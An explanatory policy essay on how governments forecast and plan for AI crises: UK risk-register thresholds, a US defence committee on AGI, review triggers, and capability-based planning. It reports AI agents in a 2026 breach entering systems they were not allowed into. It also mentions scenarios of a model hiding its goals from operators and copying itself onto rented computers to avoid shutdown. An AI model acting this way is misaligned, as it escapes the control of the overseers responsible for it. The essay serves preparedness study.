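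UK officials rank dangers by likelihood and impact in the National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies the public risk register. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this system excludes the AI risks that are hardest to predict. The register treats AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time, rather than as a possible cause of a sudden emergency. The paper also says the assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. Its sources for these limits date from 2018 and 2021, so the rules may have changed.

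The tournament forecasts from 2022 show how much such limits could matter. Superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which averages about 1 in 20,000 a year and is well above the minimum. But they gave only a one-in-a-million chance of it happening by 2030, or about 1 in 8 million a year, which is far below the minimum. On these forecasts, whether AI made the list would depend on how far ahead officials looked. AI experts gave a 0.35% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2030, or roughly 1 in 2,300 a year, so on their figures even a short horizon would not exclude AI.

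The United States has gone furthest in naming the people responsible. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence law, ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the department's chief financial officer is a member. Its duties include analysing the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI, assessing what adversaries may do with AI, and writing a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. It must meet at least every three months, and the Deputy Secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

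The law puts forecasts in front of people who control money and weapons programmes, which no crowd forecasting platform could do. But it is much weaker on the forecasts themselves, because it doesn't require probabilities or specify a finding that would oblige the department to act. It also leaves AGI undefined, as Lawfare points out, which may cause trouble because officials' advice can depend on the definition.

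Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, doubt that senior officials will give the committee enough time. It has no staff or budget of its own, and it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. Its members could hand the work to subordinates who write something that satisfies Congress and put off the difficult arguments. By 30 June 2026, there was no public sign that the committee existed, although the department did not have to announce it. The committee ends on 31 December 2027, 11 months after the report is due, and does not have to produce anything in those months. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to use that time to press for changes across the department. One senator, Jim Banks, had already asked for a briefing in March.

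### Triggers and who acts on them

A trigger could connect a forecast to a decision without depending on a committee's interest. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which observations would make them reassess their plans. For plans that assume AGI is a long way off, they suggest two such observations: AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI doing more than half of AI research.

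The same review cautions against "trip wires", or thresholds that automatically trigger a response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and outgrown tests that the designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The review concludes that thresholds are hard to specify, that people will dispute what crossing one means, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

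The history supports that conclusion less well than it seems. Governments had not promised to act if AI passed a bar examination, so it is unsurprising that they didn't. The episode could equally be used to argue for firmer commitments. The point about disputes is stronger. Mengesha and colleagues cite research on climate negotiations which found that uncertainty about where a dangerous threshold lay made countries less able to cooperate, and they expect the same with AI.

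Policymakers can follow both pieces of advice if a trigger starts a review instead of an action. For instance, a health department could decide that when AISI reports a certain result, a named official has 30 days to recommend whether hospitals must install security fixes faster. A false alarm then wastes some staff time. If each review costs £100,000 and timely action would save £50 million, the reviews break even if one in 500 leads to such action. An automatic ban would need a much more reliable trigger, because a false alarm could shut down useful services.

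RAND's two suggested triggers are also difficult to measure. METR's standard tests were unreliable above 16 hours in May 2026, so they could not have shown that AI had completed a project lasting weeks. The share of AI research done by AI is even harder to measure because companies own most of the relevant data, so an official who relies on that trigger depends on a company to report crossing it.

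Some triggers would go off too late to be useful. Sarma and colleagues would let workforce policy wait for observed job losses, but they also say that better unemployment insurance and retraining take years of legislative and administrative work. A government that wants to wait for job losses before spending has to pass the laws and set up the programmes beforehand.

### Planning what a government must be able to do

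Capability-based planning avoids much of the argument about how likely each crisis is. Planners list many different crises, work out what the government would have to do in each, and build the capabilities that are needed most often or matter most. American defence and emergency planners have used versions of this method for decades. Mengesha and colleagues have proposed applying it to AI.

A plan built for one predicted event may fail when a slightly different one arrives, as happened in Britain with Covid-19. From 2008 to 2020, an influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register. Officials were right that a pandemic was a leading danger, but their plans did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

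The team began with a library of 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. Within each class, they chose three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to match each combination. For cyber threats, the features were whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many people had the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Scenario writers use this technique to get variety, and it also lets readers see the planners' choices.

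They then listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action and a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For every scenario, a rater asks whether each capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects, each from 1 to 3.

Governments can apply different rules to the same ratings. A cautious government might want capabilities that help in as many scenarios as possible without doing much harm. Another might count only capabilities that would decisively change the outcome. So far the team has rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, and it treats the results as an illustration.

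Two capabilities, getting the right institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities. Under that rule, getting institutions to work together qualified in one of the 28 scenarios (4%), while containing deployed AI qualified in nine (32%), the highest share.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking holds up in a full study, governments could begin to prepare before they agree on how much risk to accept. That seems right for coordination, which is cheap and useful in many emergencies, but less so for containment, which may need new legal powers and technical staff. A minister who mainly wants to stop the worst outcomes would put containment first, and one who wants broad usefulness would put it lower, so the two would still have to settle their disagreement.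 The ranking could also change once the 52 unrated capabilities are rated.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response depended on 12 of the 13 capabilities. If a government has a 90% chance of having each one ready, and the chances are independent, it has a 28% chance of having all 12. The team takes this to mean that a country with some of the capabilities may in effect have none. That is probably too pessimistic, because the ratings allow only a yes or no. A government that can detect a runaway system but can't shut it down could at least warn hospitals to disconnect their networks.

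The choice of scenarios also reintroduces likelihood. The method counts every scenario equally, so adding five more cyberattacks to the library would make defences against cyberattacks look more valuable. An American list of emergency capabilities had this problem, since 12 of the 15 scenarios behind it concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that adding weights would bring back the predictions they want to avoid. They also accept that their method produces a ranking but cannot divide up a budget. A treasury choosing between £500 million for containment and the same sum for vaccine factories will still want to know which crisis is more likely.

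The proposal would fit naturally into the UK's existing National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 covered 23 of the government's response capabilities. The assessment has no set of AI scenarios, and Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what AI crises would require across departments.

### The breaches of 2026 as a test

The breach at Hugging Face in summer 2026, by AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing, allows a rough check on all this.

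British officials had scenarios that came close to what happened. One from 2023 described powerful AI agents that cause accidents after their developers release them, but OpenAI had not released the agents in this case. Take-Off, published in June 2026, describes a leading system that hides its goals from its operators. It assumes abilities for 2030 that OpenAI's agents were far from having. A department that associated loss of control with Take-Off, and thought that future remote, could have left loss of control out of its plans for 2026.

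RAND's list of indicators rightly included AI's performance on tasks that matter for national security, such as cyberattacks. In early 2026, RAND described AI as having broad knowledge but "limited ability to execute complex operational tasks autonomously". That description was out of date within months. An official following the indicator would have known that something important had changed, but she would have had no instruction to follow, because RAND had advised against committing to a response in advance.

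The two triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggested concern long software projects and the automation of AI research, so the breach met neither. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study had set a condition closer to what happened. They would raise their estimate if leading models were found to be able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The agents had entered systems they were not supposed to enter, but OpenAI stopped them. People could disagree about whether this met part of the condition or none of it, and such disputes make automatic triggers risky.

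Official forecasts that the breach could have changed are hard to find. The British scenarios have no probabilities, and the UN panel gave none in its brief on the incident, so neither had a number to revise. Surveys of experts can more easily show whether opinions have changed. The MIT team, for example, could ask its panel again how likely AI systems that pursue their own goals are to cause a catastrophe, and compare the answers with those given before the breach.

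Mengesha and colleagues ask more practical questions about a similar event, in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power would let that agency order a cloud company to shut the machines down. They propose that governments name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and find out now which companies and foreign regulators it would need to call. The UN panel could take weeks over its account of the Hugging Face breach, but an official deciding whether to cut off a running system may have only a few hours.
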